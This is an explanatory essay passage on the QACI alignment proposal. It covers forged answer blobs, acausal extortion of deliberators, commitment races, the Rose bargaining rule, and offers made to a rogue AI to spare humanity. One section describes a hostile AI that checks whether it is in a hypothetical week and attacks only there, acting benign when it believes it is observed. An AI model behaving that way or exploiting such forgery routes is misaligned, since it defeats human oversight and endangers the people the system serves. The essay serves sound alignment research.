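The published formula doesn't quite achieve this. It runs the search separately for each possible answer, so the rule discards later copies of Ana's answer but keeps a different answer that appears later. Only T reduces the later answer's weight. If a forger takes over her laptop three years (156 weeks) after the question, each forged answer has about 1/24,000 of the weight of hers. But the forger can make a million versions of the file by padding the same scoring function with different filler, and together they have about 40 times the weight of her answer. The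 repair seems simple. For each pair of programs, the AI could accept only the first valid answer of any kind.

Another change makes forgeries in unusual places less of a threat. The programs that find the question and the answer can share a description, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the raw physics, and the formula counts its length only once. Leake wanted the AI to find both blobs in the same way. If finding the answer on the same laptop takes 40 more bits, and finding a forged one spelled out in lights across the Moon takes 120, the forgery starts with an 80-bit disadvantage.

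Answers also carry a signature. Without one, the AI would accept whatever string was easiest to find, such as a stretch of zeros in blank memory. So Ana's program joins her answer π to the question k, puts the result through a hash function and attaches the output:

Sign(π, k) = ExpensiveHash(π ‖ k) ‖ π

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows another. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random and changes completely if the input changes at all. A stretch of zeros almost certainly won't begin with its own hash. The hash function here is deliberately slow to compute, so that f can't take an unsigned string, compute its signature and return both as if they had been found together. Leake and Persson would like a formal way to check that neither f and g nor the AI computes the hash, but don't have one yet.

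QACI's signatures rule out accidental matches, though one reader couldn't see any purpose in them. Excluding deliberate forgeries is left to the rules about time. An ordinary digital signature depends on a secret key that only the signer has. QACI's signatures have no secret, so anyone who knows the question and has enough computing power can sign any answer. An AI that has taken over a planet would have more computing power than Ana's laptop, so it could forge them. A secret key would keep out a forger who couldn't read Ana's laptop, but not one who had seized it or was simulating it.

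### Fixing the date of the question

The designers also make two large observation blobs, one before the question and one after it. The first might be a copy of Wikipedia or a language model, and the second is mostly the same material with newer content. The AI looks for the question in the future of the first observation. It also checks that the second observation is more in the question's future than the question is in the second observation's future. Leake calls this comparison "a bit hacky".

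An accidental match was already unlikely, and it is now even less likely because it has to include all the blobs in the right order. The observations also tell the AI a lot about Earth, which helps it guess what Ana would write. They barely hinder a copier, since anybody who can read the laptop can read Wikipedia. An alien that tries every string in its own branch has billions more bits to guess. But the history that really produced Wikipedia also depended on many unlikely events, so it's hard to say whether the alien's version or the real one loses more weight.

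Leake suggests replacing the fixed observation with a kind of index to the internet, which would fetch each entry only when the AI looked it up. A forger would then need a convincing response to anything the AI might check. This might help against forgery across quantum branches, but it would mean connecting a powerful AI to the internet before anyone knew it was safe. Leake thinks this probably makes the idea unworkable.

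The rule about the earliest world-state also applies to the question, and it excludes some copies as intended. If somebody duplicates the question blob on the same laptop a year later, a program that can read both copies counts only the first. But each pair of programs has its own earliest match. A program that reads lights on the Moon does not read the laptop, so the first copy it finds is the forger's.

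A forger can avoid nearly all of T's penalty for such a late copy by reproducing the first observation as well, because T measures the question's delay from that observation. Suppose that Ana's team makes the first observation on Sunday and the question on Monday, 86,400 seconds later, while the forger displays its copies one second apart. T is then about 7.5 billion times as high for the forged question as for the real one. The forger's copy of the first observation loses almost nothing by being late, since its delay is counted from the beginning of the universe, and a thousand more years make little difference. Leake and Persson don't discuss this case, but their formula seems to favor a forger who copies both and displays them in quick succession.

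A forger in another universe has a further advantage, because the AI treats each universe as a separate hypothesis and the forger's universe contains no earlier, real Ana for the rule to prefer. Everything inside the forgery can happen in the right order, from the first observation to the launch of the AI. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* had already mentioned a related danger, that hostile programs in the Solomonoff prior might control much of the weight, and expressed the hope that the right decision theory would deal with them.

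Dating the deliberation works best against the AI that QACI is meant to guide, because that AI can't go back and change Ana's week. Leake originally proposed to locate the AI with its own blob and require Ana's answer to come before the AI. The published formula leaves the AI out, because Leake and Persson weren't convinced that a tighter connection would prevent the failures that worried them. The formula places the question before the second observation, which exists before the launch, but sets no such limit on the answer.

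### A hostile AI inside the week

Each hypothetical week begins with the same Monday morning as the real week but a different file. Small differences soon grow, so somebody in one of these weeks might launch a hostile AI, even though the real week passed safely. For example, if the chance were one in a million per week and the deliberation took ten million weeks, the designers should expect about ten such launches.

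The hostile AI could then write its own answer and sign it. Dating doesn't prevent this, because the week only comes before the launch of the designers' AI, and another AI may be launched earlier. The time weight makes the problem worse by favoring faster answers. If Ana needs seven days and the hostile AI answers after three, its answer has (7/3)², or more than five times, the weight of hers. If the designers' AI accepted only the first valid answer, Ana's wouldn't count at all.

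An AI in Ana's office might even know that it was in a hypothetical week. Unlike Nelson's rogue AI, which couldn't tell whether it was real, this AI could open the file and see whether it contained noise or English. It could then do nothing suspicious in the real week and attack only in the hypothetical ones.

Running several weeks side by side works well against trucks, because the next Ana can see that an answer is missing. But a hostile answer arrives on time and looks reasonable. The next Ana has to read it to judge it, and by then it may have persuaded her. Shorter intervals wouldn't obviously help, since she would need more of them to do the same amount of thinking. The designers could record the blob years before they launch their AI, when nobody is close to building a dangerous one. That would reduce the risk in each week, but Ana would start with older knowledge.

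Ana could also create the attacker herself. If she asked for the output of a vast search for the best theory of ethics, the search might produce a program with its own goals, which would choose its output to influence whoever read it. She could avoid very large calculations, or wait until earlier Anas had proved that a particular one was safe. Both policies rely on her caution over thousands or millions of weeks, and the mathematics doesn't enforce either.

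Leake lists resistance to hostile AIs inside the intervals as an open problem. Such an attack can succeed even if the AI has found the right laptop, the right question and the right Ana, so better blobs wouldn't prevent it.

### Accidental and deliberate mistakes

Leake distinguishes two ways the AI could settle on the wrong blob. In a naive mislocation, it finds bits that match by chance, perhaps in a random fluctuation somewhere in space. In an adversarial mislocation, someone has arranged for it to find matching bits. Naive mislocations are hopefully not a serious problem, because the AI averages over all locations and the random scores should mostly cancel.

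In the valley example, the real Ana's expected scores are 8 for the forest and 2 for the computers. Suppose 90% of the weight goes to accidental locations, whose scores average 5 for both. The forest gets 5.3 (a tenth of 8, plus nine tenths of 5) and the computers get 4.7, so the forest stays. If planted Anas have that 90% instead, the computers win by 9.2 to 0.8, as before.

The accidents cancel out only if they have no common bias, and they might have one. The AI ignores any answer that isn't a valid scoring function, so the answers that are valid by chance are probably short, simple expressions. If many of them give higher scores to longer commands, for example, the AI will favor long commands. An AI that searches through an enormous number of actions could find one that scores well because of such a bias.

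The limits on scores are a more dependable protection. Since every scoring function must stay between 0 and 1, a planted Ana can't make up for a small weight by claiming that a trillion times as much is at stake. The formula also rescales the answers at each location so that their weights add up to one. Leake wanted this so that a real Ana wouldn't lose influence if the complicated way she organized her deliberation made her answers hard to find, but it helps forged locations in the same way.

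Leake expects most adversarial mislocations to come from hostile alien superintelligences and from AIs on Earth, possibly including some that QACI itself produces. The main hope is that the deliberators will work out a decision theory that makes these attacks harmless. QACI might also use Rose, a bargaining rule designed to resist threats, to combine the scoring functions instead of simply averaging them.

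A problem with relying on the deliberators is that Ana can help only if the AI gives her enough weight to begin with. If most of the weight has already gone to planted Anas, they will work out the decision theory instead, and their makers will have chosen what they think of it.

### What came after the blob

Critics of the early descriptions thought the plan was so complicated that it gave an intelligent adversary too many assumptions to attack. One of them also raised the problem of aliens who fake the whole scene for every possible file, and concluded that the deliberation itself would have to resist acausal tampering. A commenter under Leake's explanation objected that QACI requires so much of its AI that it might not work until the AI was strongly superintelligent. The commenter preferred a plan in which people could increase an AI's abilities gradually and stop as soon as it could do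 what they needed.

In comments posted by November 2024, Leake described a simpler version, QACI 2, that would drop the blob and define the user as whatever interacts with the computer running the AI. This is close to Kosoy's later idea of a tight loop between the AI and its user, and it would bring back her problem of a simulator who gets into the loop. Leake then came to regard QACI 2 as superseded by a third proposal, the epistemic state prior (ESP).

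*epistemic states as a potential benign prior* calls malign priors a strong crux in designing an AI's goal, because any method of identifying the user has to draw its hypotheses from some prior. The new proposal, ESP, would replace the simplicity prior over programs with a prior over what the user believes. If Ana tells the AI that the Moon is smaller than the Earth and the Earth is smaller than the Sun, the AI should infer that she probably thinks the Moon is smaller than the Sun. But because nobody draws every logical consequence of their beliefs, the AI shouldn't assume that Ana has.

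The AI wouldn't need to find the exact Ana either. A rough model of her would be enough if it matched what she had said so far and would use any power it was given to build an AI that served the real, physical Ana. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* calls this "cooperating back to the real user". This pointer tolerates more error than QACI's, because an approximate Ana could correct the AI's mistake about who she is.

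The hope is that a hostile hypothesis would have trouble passing as Ana. An agent that imitated her until it was ready to attack would need much stranger beliefs than someone who had been sincere all along, so ESP would give it less weight. But the makers of a planted Ana could give her sincere beliefs that lead to the conclusion they want. ESP's best protection against her is that it wouldn't use hypotheses about whole universes, so it would have no reason to favor opinions that somebody in a simple universe had chosen.

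It's uncertain whether such a prior can exist. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* describes its own formulas as mostly "pseudomath". It considers adding rules of inference, with more weight for simpler ones, so that the AI could predict which conclusions Ana would reach. But weighting inference rules by simplicity is very similar to weighting programs by length, which ESP was supposed to replace.

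## Threats and offers aimed at the deliberators, 2014 to 2026

A better blob or a better prior can only help the AI find the right Ana. The AI will then follow whatever she concludes, and she may reach her conclusion because she correctly works out how a distant mind would punish or reward her for it. That mind can get its way without anyone planting a simulation and without the AI making a mistake.

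### What Ana would have to know

Suppose a superintelligence in another galaxy wants Ana's valley to hold computers rather than forest. It can threaten her without any contact if three conditions hold:

- It can predict how her deliberation would go, including how she would respond to a threat.
- She can work out that it exists, what it wants and what it would do if she refused.
- She has good reason to believe it would carry out the threat, even though punishing her after she refused would gain it nothing.

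Ordinary people don't meet the second condition. Raemon (2023) wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* for visitors to the forum LessWrong who had frightened themselves with this subject, often after reading about Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. Raemon argues that making a specific deal with such an AI requires a detailed model of it, which would probably take a brain the size of a planet, so somebody who vaguely imagines a hostile AI hasn't given it any influence. A blackmailer would also rather have people believe its threat than use resources to carry it out, so a victim who can't tell a real threat from a bluff has little reason to give in.

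This argument is reassuring on Ana's first day, but less so after she has had 800 years with a good library and vast computing power. A commenter under Raemon's post said more generally that the argument stops working once advanced AI exists. The commenter wanted AIs whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they could correct their users' errors.

Even a very capable Ana might fail to single out one threatener. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an essay that defends such trades, objected that there are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, and that even a superintelligence couldn't work out what each of them would decide. Another reader compared the problem to Pascal's wager, in which a person worships God for a possible infinite reward but forgets that rival gods might want something else. For every agent that would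 punish Ana for choosing the forest, there might be another that would punish her for choosing the computers.

Rival threats cancel out only if they are equally strong. If Ana thinks 60% of the pressure favors computers and 40% favors forest, a net 20% still favors computers. A long deliberation is also a good way to find out which side is stronger.

There is a little evidence about how today's AI systems behave in such situations. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied acausal interactions between agents whose interests only partly agree. A commenter thought the results showed that language models lean towards superrationality (choosing on the assumption that similar agents will choose alike), but added that real cooperation at a distance between different models would need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities.

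### When a threat pays

Let p be the chance that Ana gives in, s the value to the outside agent of what it wins if she does, and c the cost of carrying out the threat if she doesn't. The threat is worth making only if

p·s > (1 − p)·c,

which is the same as p > c / (s + c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 20 and c is 1. The threatener then gains on average if the chance that Ana gives in is more than 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

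| Ana's chance of giving in | Cost of carrying out the threat | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 17.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | −0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.019 |

In the first row, Ana considers each threat as it comes and usually gives in if the punishment is worse than the demand. In the second, she refuses almost every time, so an agent that predicts her correctly leaves her alone, and she rarely suffers for refusing. The formula doesn't include the size of the punishment. A worse threat helps the agent only if it makes Ana more likely to give in, so an agent that expects her to refuse regardless has no reason to devise one.

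In the third row, Ana is as firm as before, but the threat takes a thousandth of the resources to carry out, so it is now worth making. A mind that controls whole galaxies could punish simulated people using very little of its resources, and Ana would have to be firmer than perhaps any human has ever been to deter it.

She would also have to keep refusing for a long time. A 1,000-year QACI deliberation lasts about 52,000 weeks. If each week carries a one in a million chance that she talks herself out of refusing and her successors accept the change, the chance that this happens at some point is about 5%, which is just enough to make the threat in the first two rows worthwhile.

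Mistaken predictions are a separate problem. Suppose Ana would never give in, but the agent wrongly thinks there is a 10% chance that she would. It expects to gain 1.1 by threatening her, so it commits to the threat. She refuses, and it carries out the punishment, which leaves both of them worse off.

Economists have studied a similar problem between parties who do interact. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a player who claims some resources and a responder who sees the claim imperfectly and either accepts or contests it. They sometimes fight even though each knows the other's preferences perfectly, and the risk rises as the responder sees the claim less clearly. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter greedy claims as long as both players see the same evidence about each claim, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it. Ana and a distant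 agent are even worse off, because each has only a private model of the other and never learns how accurate it was.

Unlike a threat, a bribe costs the agent something only if Ana accepts. If the promised reward would cost the agent b, the offer is worth making whenever s is greater than b, even if the chance of success is small. By refusing every offer, Ana would only lose deals she might have wanted.

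### Committing before the other side does

Ana's refusal protects her only if the agent considers it before committing to the threat. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares races to commit first to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

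Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and a coward, because it gives in to any credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

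An agent gives way to the commitments it already knows about when it decides, whenever they were made, so a distant agent that commits a billion years after Ana's death could still be "first". This is awkward for a long deliberation because the more Ana learns about distant minds, the more commitments she discovers, and each one may look like a fact she has to accept. If she decides on her first morning never to give in to threats, she avoids this problem but makes one of her most important decisions when she knows least.

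Hasty commitments can also clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that the other considers bullying, and they end up in an all-out war that neither can stop.

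Kokotajlo argues that even an AI that becomes superintelligent may not avoid this, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it is wise. Human threats are fairly rare, partly because people can't reliably bind themselves to carry them out. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't do it. An AI could make the same kind of threat credible by changing its own code. Ana can't rewrite herself, but the AI will follow the goal she chooses, so her final verdict can contain a binding commitment.

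Yudkowsky has suggested a way to keep small disagreements about fairness from ending in conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben must agree on how to divide £100, or they both get nothing. Ana thinks £50 each is fair, but Ben demands £60. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so Ben expects slightly less than the £50 he would get from an even split. Ana still expects about £33, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. If Ben demanded £90, she would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

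*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until after making its own commitment. Four days after publishing it, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might keep a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

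Another suggestion is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done. That might work for AIs on Earth, but nobody could enforce it on agents in different galaxies.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, describes credible commitments as both useful and dangerous. An AI might deploy a subagent bound to instructions that anyone can inspect. Two AIs could then each promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise, which would let them trust each other. But they could also bind themselves to demands that can't both be met.

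### What the Rose rule ignores

QACI might combine scoring functions using Rose ("random-order surplus extraction"), a bargaining rule meant to stop anyone from gaining by becoming more dangerous.

Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben has a field where he can grow maize, which is worth £41 to him and nothing to her, or leave a meadow, which is worth £20 to him and £60 to her. The meadow is worth more in total, so they should agree on it and one should pay the other. An older rule, the CoCo value, starts from what would happen if each tried to do well and make the other do badly, then splits the gains from cooperation equally. Under this rule, Ben benefits from buying a loudspeaker that could make Ana's life £1,000 worse at no cost to him.

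| Rule | Ana, no loudspeaker | Ben, no loudspeaker | Ana, with loudspeaker | Ben, with loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | £19.50 | £60.50 | −£480.50 | £560.50 |
| Rose | £39 | £41 | £39 | £41 |

Under Rose, Ana pays Ben just enough to leave him as well off as he would be with maize, and the loudspeaker makes no difference. For two parties, the rule is

Ana's share = ½M + ½(A − B).

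M is the largest total they can reach together, here £80. A is the most Ana could get by acting first and paying Ben the minimum he would need to cooperate, here £39. B is the most Ben could get by acting first and paying Ana her minimum, here £41. The loudspeaker would harm Ana equally whatever she did, so it would lower both the total and the minimum she would accept by £1,000. B is the total minus that minimum, so it would stay the same. With more than two parties, the rule averages over every order in which they could act.

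Rose offers less protection when the harm depends on what the victim does. Suppose Ana can keep her orchard, worth £50 to her, or replace it with a barn for Ben, worth £10 to her and £30 to him. Without a loudspeaker, she keeps the orchard and owes him nothing. If Ben's loudspeaker can be set to sound unless she builds the barn, B rises from 0 to £30. Rose then gives Ana £35 and Ben £15, so she keeps the orchard but pays him £15 to leave the loudspeaker off. He would get the same £15 even if the loudspeaker could do £1 million of damage. Rose therefore limits his gain in proportion to the value of his demand.

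That is an improvement, but acausal extortion always takes the form "do this or I will punish you", so it is among the threats that still benefit the threatener under Rose. If both sides became expert at such threats, each would do roughly as well as if a coin toss decided who got their way. The rule's inventor later described a successor that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that a lot of work remained.

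Rose also takes everybody's preferences as given. Its inventor considered a shared house with a bomb that wants to explode and would need a dollar to compensate it for not exploding. An early version of the rule for several players gave the bomb less than it could get by exploding, so it would explode. The final version guarantees every player at least what it could secure alone, so somebody has to pay the bomb. An outside agent could exploit this by creating minds that sincerely want to destroy whatever Ana values. The rule also doesn't decide who may take part in the bargaining, so a planted Ana whose scoring function reached that stage would get a share too.

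### Influence by invitation

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes inviting distant AIs to influence ours, in case nobody works out how to implement CEV in time. The designers would make their AI want an object that it couldn't produce by itself but that distant AIs could produce with very few resources. Bostrom calls this object a cookie, and it might be a particular one-megabyte file. Distant AIs would make cookies, and in return our AI would let them influence part of what it did. The hope is that some of them would use this influence to help people.

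A superintelligence has to be able to guess the recipe, but a civilization like ours can't be able to. The guess doesn't have to be right the first time, since a superintelligence could easily try a septillion different files.

In simplified form, the AI's goal is to maximize

U = U₁(1 + γU₂).

U₁ is the AI's main goal, U₂ is the fraction of distant AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the designers have mistakenly made U₁ count only paperclips. Persuading another 1% of distant AIs to make a cookie would raise U by about 0.1%. An AI with 100 billion galaxies would give up as many as 100 million of them to achieve this. (Bostrom says a billion, but his formula gives a tenth of that.) Suppose the distant AIs capture only 1% of this gain, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values get only 1% of the weight in their decisions.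 People would still receive about 100 galaxies.

An AI that rewards outsiders can also give them bad incentives. If U₂ counted every superintelligence, a distant AI could increase its influence by making copies of itself. Rivals would do the same, and together they might use up as many resources as the influence was worth. Bostrom would therefore count only independently originating AIs, meaning those that no other superintelligence created, directly or indirectly. A distant AI would then gain nothing by copying itself, though it could still benefit by preventing rivals from arising. He would also limit the offer to a fixed number of the nearest AIs, since an unlimited number would leave each with too little influence to justify even a cookie that takes few resources.

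Ana could borrow the filter and ignore the wishes of any agent that another superintelligence had created. This would stop outsiders from multiplying themselves to gain votes, but it would do nothing about a single extorter that had arisen independently. As the proposal's other protection, the designers choose γ, which caps how much the AI will give up for cookies, but an extorter has no reason to respect such a cap.

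### Deferring to a cosmic host

A decade later, Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) went further, treating deference to distant minds as a possible duty. The cosmic host is whatever agent or group of agents has preferences that dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilizations, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, other universes may exist, and we may live in a simulation. Its members might have agreed on norms, and he suggests that any superintelligence we build should respect them.

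The host could influence places it can't reach by controlling other places that their inhabitants care about. It would treat those other places better or worse depending on how it expected the inhabitants to act. An acausal bribe or threat works the same way, but Bostrom gives moral as well as prudential reasons for going along. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger strong enough to close it still has a reason not to. The host might also know more about morality than we do. Its members would surpass us in nearly every other field, so it would be odd if we were the best judges of right and wrong.

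If Ana accepted all this, she might make the host's wishes part of her verdict. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which an AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. He also remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect", so Ana might come to distrust the calculations that support refusing threats.

The passengers on the train aren't threatening anyone, and their request is easy to grant. The host's norms might be less benign. Bostrom lists several ways votes might be divided across the cosmos, including giving more to more powerful civilizations, and he says we shouldn't insist on the one that seems fairest to us. If power counts, the agents best able to extort Ana would also have the most say in the norms she was supposed to respect. His argument about moral knowledge is stronger, because it gives her a reason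 to consider what other minds would think even if they could do nothing to her.

### Critch's case for calm

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) argues that careful reasoning doesn't support fears about acausal trade. Stories about such trade usually involve one civilization simulating another that is simulating the first, and so on. Critch thinks that distant agents would need much less computation to write proofs about each other, and that they would do better to work out what most civilizations value than to bargain with one frightening partner at a time. In his view, this would produce a kind of society with norms, and moral philosophers have been roughly working out those norms for centuries.

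The proofs rely on Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "everyone keeps the norm", and let □x mean that there is a proof of x. The lemma says that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable too. So if everyone will keep the norm once there is a proof that x is true if provable, then everyone keeps it. The proof takes six lines and doesn't need an endless chain of simulations.

Critch expects many of the norms to be about boundaries and consent. In his examples, distant civilizations should get our permission before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or with their ideas, and anyone allowed to affect a person's beliefs should give them true and helpful ones. A society that enforced these norms would protect Ana from most of the attacks that worry Yudkowsky and Leake.

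But Critch doesn't claim that everyone obeys the norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and follow them. He also says the norms won't solve AI safety. A commenter under his post pointed out that if civilizations often lose control of their AIs, most of the society might consist of AIs that nobody wanted. The commenter also asked why civilizations wouldn't merge their goals into one. Critch replied that a merger needs norms about boundaries too, because one party could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share.

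A reviewer agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation, but doubted that the norms would resemble human morality. Most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we can't yet guess. They might not count humans as members worth protecting, or might decide that our treatment of animals had already disqualified us. The reviewer also found the mathematics unconvincing, because searching for proofs is intractable and the known results cover only very simple games.

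Critch's argument works well against the image of a lone monster that everyone must obey, but it helps Ana less. Where threats take little effort, a norm that almost everybody follows would not stop the few who don't. His point about proofs may even make her position worse, because Raemon's reassurance depends on how hard it is to model a distant mind in detail. An anxious reader commenting on Raemon's post found it "a bit more scary" that agents could reason about each other without simulations.

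### Telling an offer from a threat

Ana needs to tell fair deals from extortion, but she may not be able to do so by looking only at her own options. Suppose two distant agents each want computers in her valley, and each controls two valleys in its own galaxy. A forested valley is worth 10 to Ana wherever it is. The first agent would normally leave its valleys bare, but will plant trees in both if she agrees. The second would normally leave its forests standing, but will burn both if she refuses.

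| | If the agent ignored Ana | If she goes along | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would plant forests | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent that would burn forests | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Going along is worth 20 and refusing is worth 10 in both rows. If Ana looked only at the consequences of her choice, she would go along both times. She does better with a policy of going along only if the result is better than if the agent had ignored her. The first agent predicts that she will go along, so it plants its forests and she gets 20. The second predicts that she will refuse, so it gains nothing by threatening her. It leaves its forests alone, and she gets 30.

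To use this policy, Ana has to know what each agent would have done otherwise, and agents may try to disguise this. An agent could burn its forests early and then offer to replant them, or create a mind that really enjoys burning forests and ask to be paid for restraining it. Ana could refuse to reward changes that an agent made only to improve its bargaining position, but she would need to know much about its history and motives. Kokotajlo's example of two warring AIs shows what can happen when both sides have such a policy but disagree about which starting point to measure from.

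Even a fair offer can corrupt Ana's judgment. If a distant agent promises to plant forests because Ana values them, she can weigh that like any other consequence of her verdict. But a promise to run a blissful simulation of Ana herself is a bribe, because the designers asked her to work out good values, not to benefit herself. With a crowd of deliberators, an agent could bribe a majority and leave everyone else worse off.

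Outsiders can also give her honest reasons, which would carry the same weight even if nobody could reward or punish her. She may realize that the computers would house minds whose happiness matters, or that nearly every thoughtful being would reject one of her assumptions. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) develops the second idea. It considers which answer a very diverse population of intelligent beings would give to a moral question if they all tried to give the same one without communicating. A single agent would have trouble changing that answer by committing to a threat. But the participants reason partly from the pressures that shape successful civilizations, and some civilizations may have succeeded by bullying others.

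Ana would have to choose her policy before learning what particular agents had committed to, or their commitments could influence the policy. But she couldn't apply it until she had studied those agents closely enough to know what they would have done without her.

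## How the threat differs from a malign prior, 2024 to 2026

A threat can sway Ana even if everything she believes is true, whereas captors and planted simulations work by changing what the AI believes. People often treat captors and planted simulations as one problem. If they are one problem, a prior without captors would also deal with the planted Anas. Several writers re-examined the malign prior argument from 2024 onwards, and their disagreements affect whether such a prior would be enough.

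### Can captors see what they are steering?

In 2024 a critic expanded the objection that captors can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. The captors can influence the universal prior because it gives weight to their program, but they can't work out what effect they are having. They may have no influence over the computable predictors that resemble it, which they can study.

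The critic expected useful predictors to favor fast programs, because people making decisions can't wait for a program to compute a universe from its beginning. The captors' program is extremely slow because it has to compute billions of years of irrelevant events before it reaches the record. A practical predictor would therefore give it hardly any weight.

The captors would also have to simulate themselves. A predictor that gives weight to their program may have to run it, so a simulation of that predictor contains a second set of captors running their own simulation. Each level is slower than the one above, so by the time the simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads the captors' signal, that moment would be long past in the captors' own world. The critic thought the captors might guess in advance where a predictor would read, but would struggle to know which answer they wanted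 it to give, since that requires forecasting another world's future in detail.

A defender of the malign prior argument replied that when ten experts compete to advise a government, one of them can guess how the officials decide whom to trust, and exploit their method, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. Similarly, a chess program can play quite well even if it assumes that moves deep in its search are random. The critic answered that an engineer who ignores the thin layer of air clinging to a wing will badly miscalculate the forces on the wing, however thin the layer is. Leaving out the captors' approximations might also change the whole result.

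Another participant raised a version of the grandfather paradox, in which captors read a prediction of their own signal and then send a different one. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle always finds a consistent prediction in such cases, but it may have to predict random noise. The defender pointed out that captors don't have to contradict the prediction. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals would be sent after being predicted, the prediction still carries 99 bits of information.

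Nobody in the exchange had a formal model that could settle it. The objection is strong against captors who must simulate everything exactly, but weaker against an AI that reasons about distant civilizations in general terms, as Kosoy expects. It is also weaker in Ana's case, because a captor who writes her verdict can write down its own values without forecasting consequences, as it would have to do to sway a war or an election.

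### Why a sceptic partly gave way

Cole Wyeth used to think that a correct belief in simulators couldn't be an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025), he explains that he now thinks attackers can exploit a mistake in Solomonoff's method, which doesn't assume that anything is computing it. The method needs extra bits to specify that its observations come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than from inside a star, and the anthropic update saves attackers many of those bits.

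People already know that a predictor has to run on something. Solomonoff's method treats this fact as improbable, so it may assign simulators a higher probability than people should. Wyeth compares this reasoning to an argument for intelligent design, which he shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." In that argument, you are unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so a thinking being probably made you.

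He also reports an argument from Wei Dai about two universes with the same laws but different starting conditions. In one, a civilization builds a trillion full-size replicas of a planet in the other, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. To pick out the original planet or any replica, a program must specify the laws, the starting conditions and a location. Each replica should therefore have about as much weight as the original, and together they should far outweigh it. The builders can also abandon a replica after interfering and start another from an untouched copy, so years without visible interference wouldn't reduce the replicas' share of the weight.

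Wyeth replied that the program must also specify when the interference happens. Pivotal moments tend to have short descriptions, but fewer than 2²⁰ moments, about a million, can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Even if each were a different second, they would make up only 0.1% of the seconds in 32 years. The predictor should therefore gradually learn to predict no interference, though for a long time it might keep giving interference some probability around important events, such as the launch of an AI that follows Ana's verdict.

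The captors face other obstacles. Their universe has to be simple, and life has to evolve there early, because a late date may take many bits to specify. They need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals they can't simulate properly. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but his best guess is that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

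### Ten planets for one

The question of whether copies count also came up in a more hopeful setting. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) revived Nelson's plan to restrain a rogue AI, with better rewards. Under this plan, if people ever build an aligned superintelligence, they would use it to simulate many societies in which a young AI has just seized power. An AI that leaves people alive and free on Earth, and binds itself never to harm them, would receive ten planets in the real universe. It would have to bind itself before it became clever enough to test whether it was in a simulation.

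Let q be the AI's probability of being in such a simulation. Sparing people costs it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if

10q > 1 − q,

or when q is greater than 1/11, about 9%. Matolcsi acknowledges that leaving people alone might also delay the AI's expansion. A year's delay could cost it up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, which is far more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to raise their offer.

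Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the survivors would have enough to trade. If success depended on 75 quantum events, each with even odds, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ would contain anyone to make the offer. Matolcsi quotes Soares's estimate that they would struggle to get back a single star. Soares also thought the survivors couldn't tell which AI to trade with, since some AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks.

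Matolcsi answered that the simulated AI doesn't have to resemble the real one. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants corkscrews, and both know that exactly one of them is in a simulation, but not which one. Both will then give up a planet for a chance to win ten.

Soares and Matolcsi then argued about how likely a young AI is to be simulated. Suppose there are 2ᴺ equally likely kinds of young AI. Soares reasoned that a simulator would pick any particular kind with a probability of only 2⁻ᴺ, so a real AI should be very confident that it is real. Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which kinds arise naturally either. Its own features are just as surprising if it is real, so the factor of 2⁻ᴺ applies to both possibilities and cancels. If half of all civilizations align their AI, and each of those runs two simulations of a takeover, there are two simulated takeovers for every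 real one. A young AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

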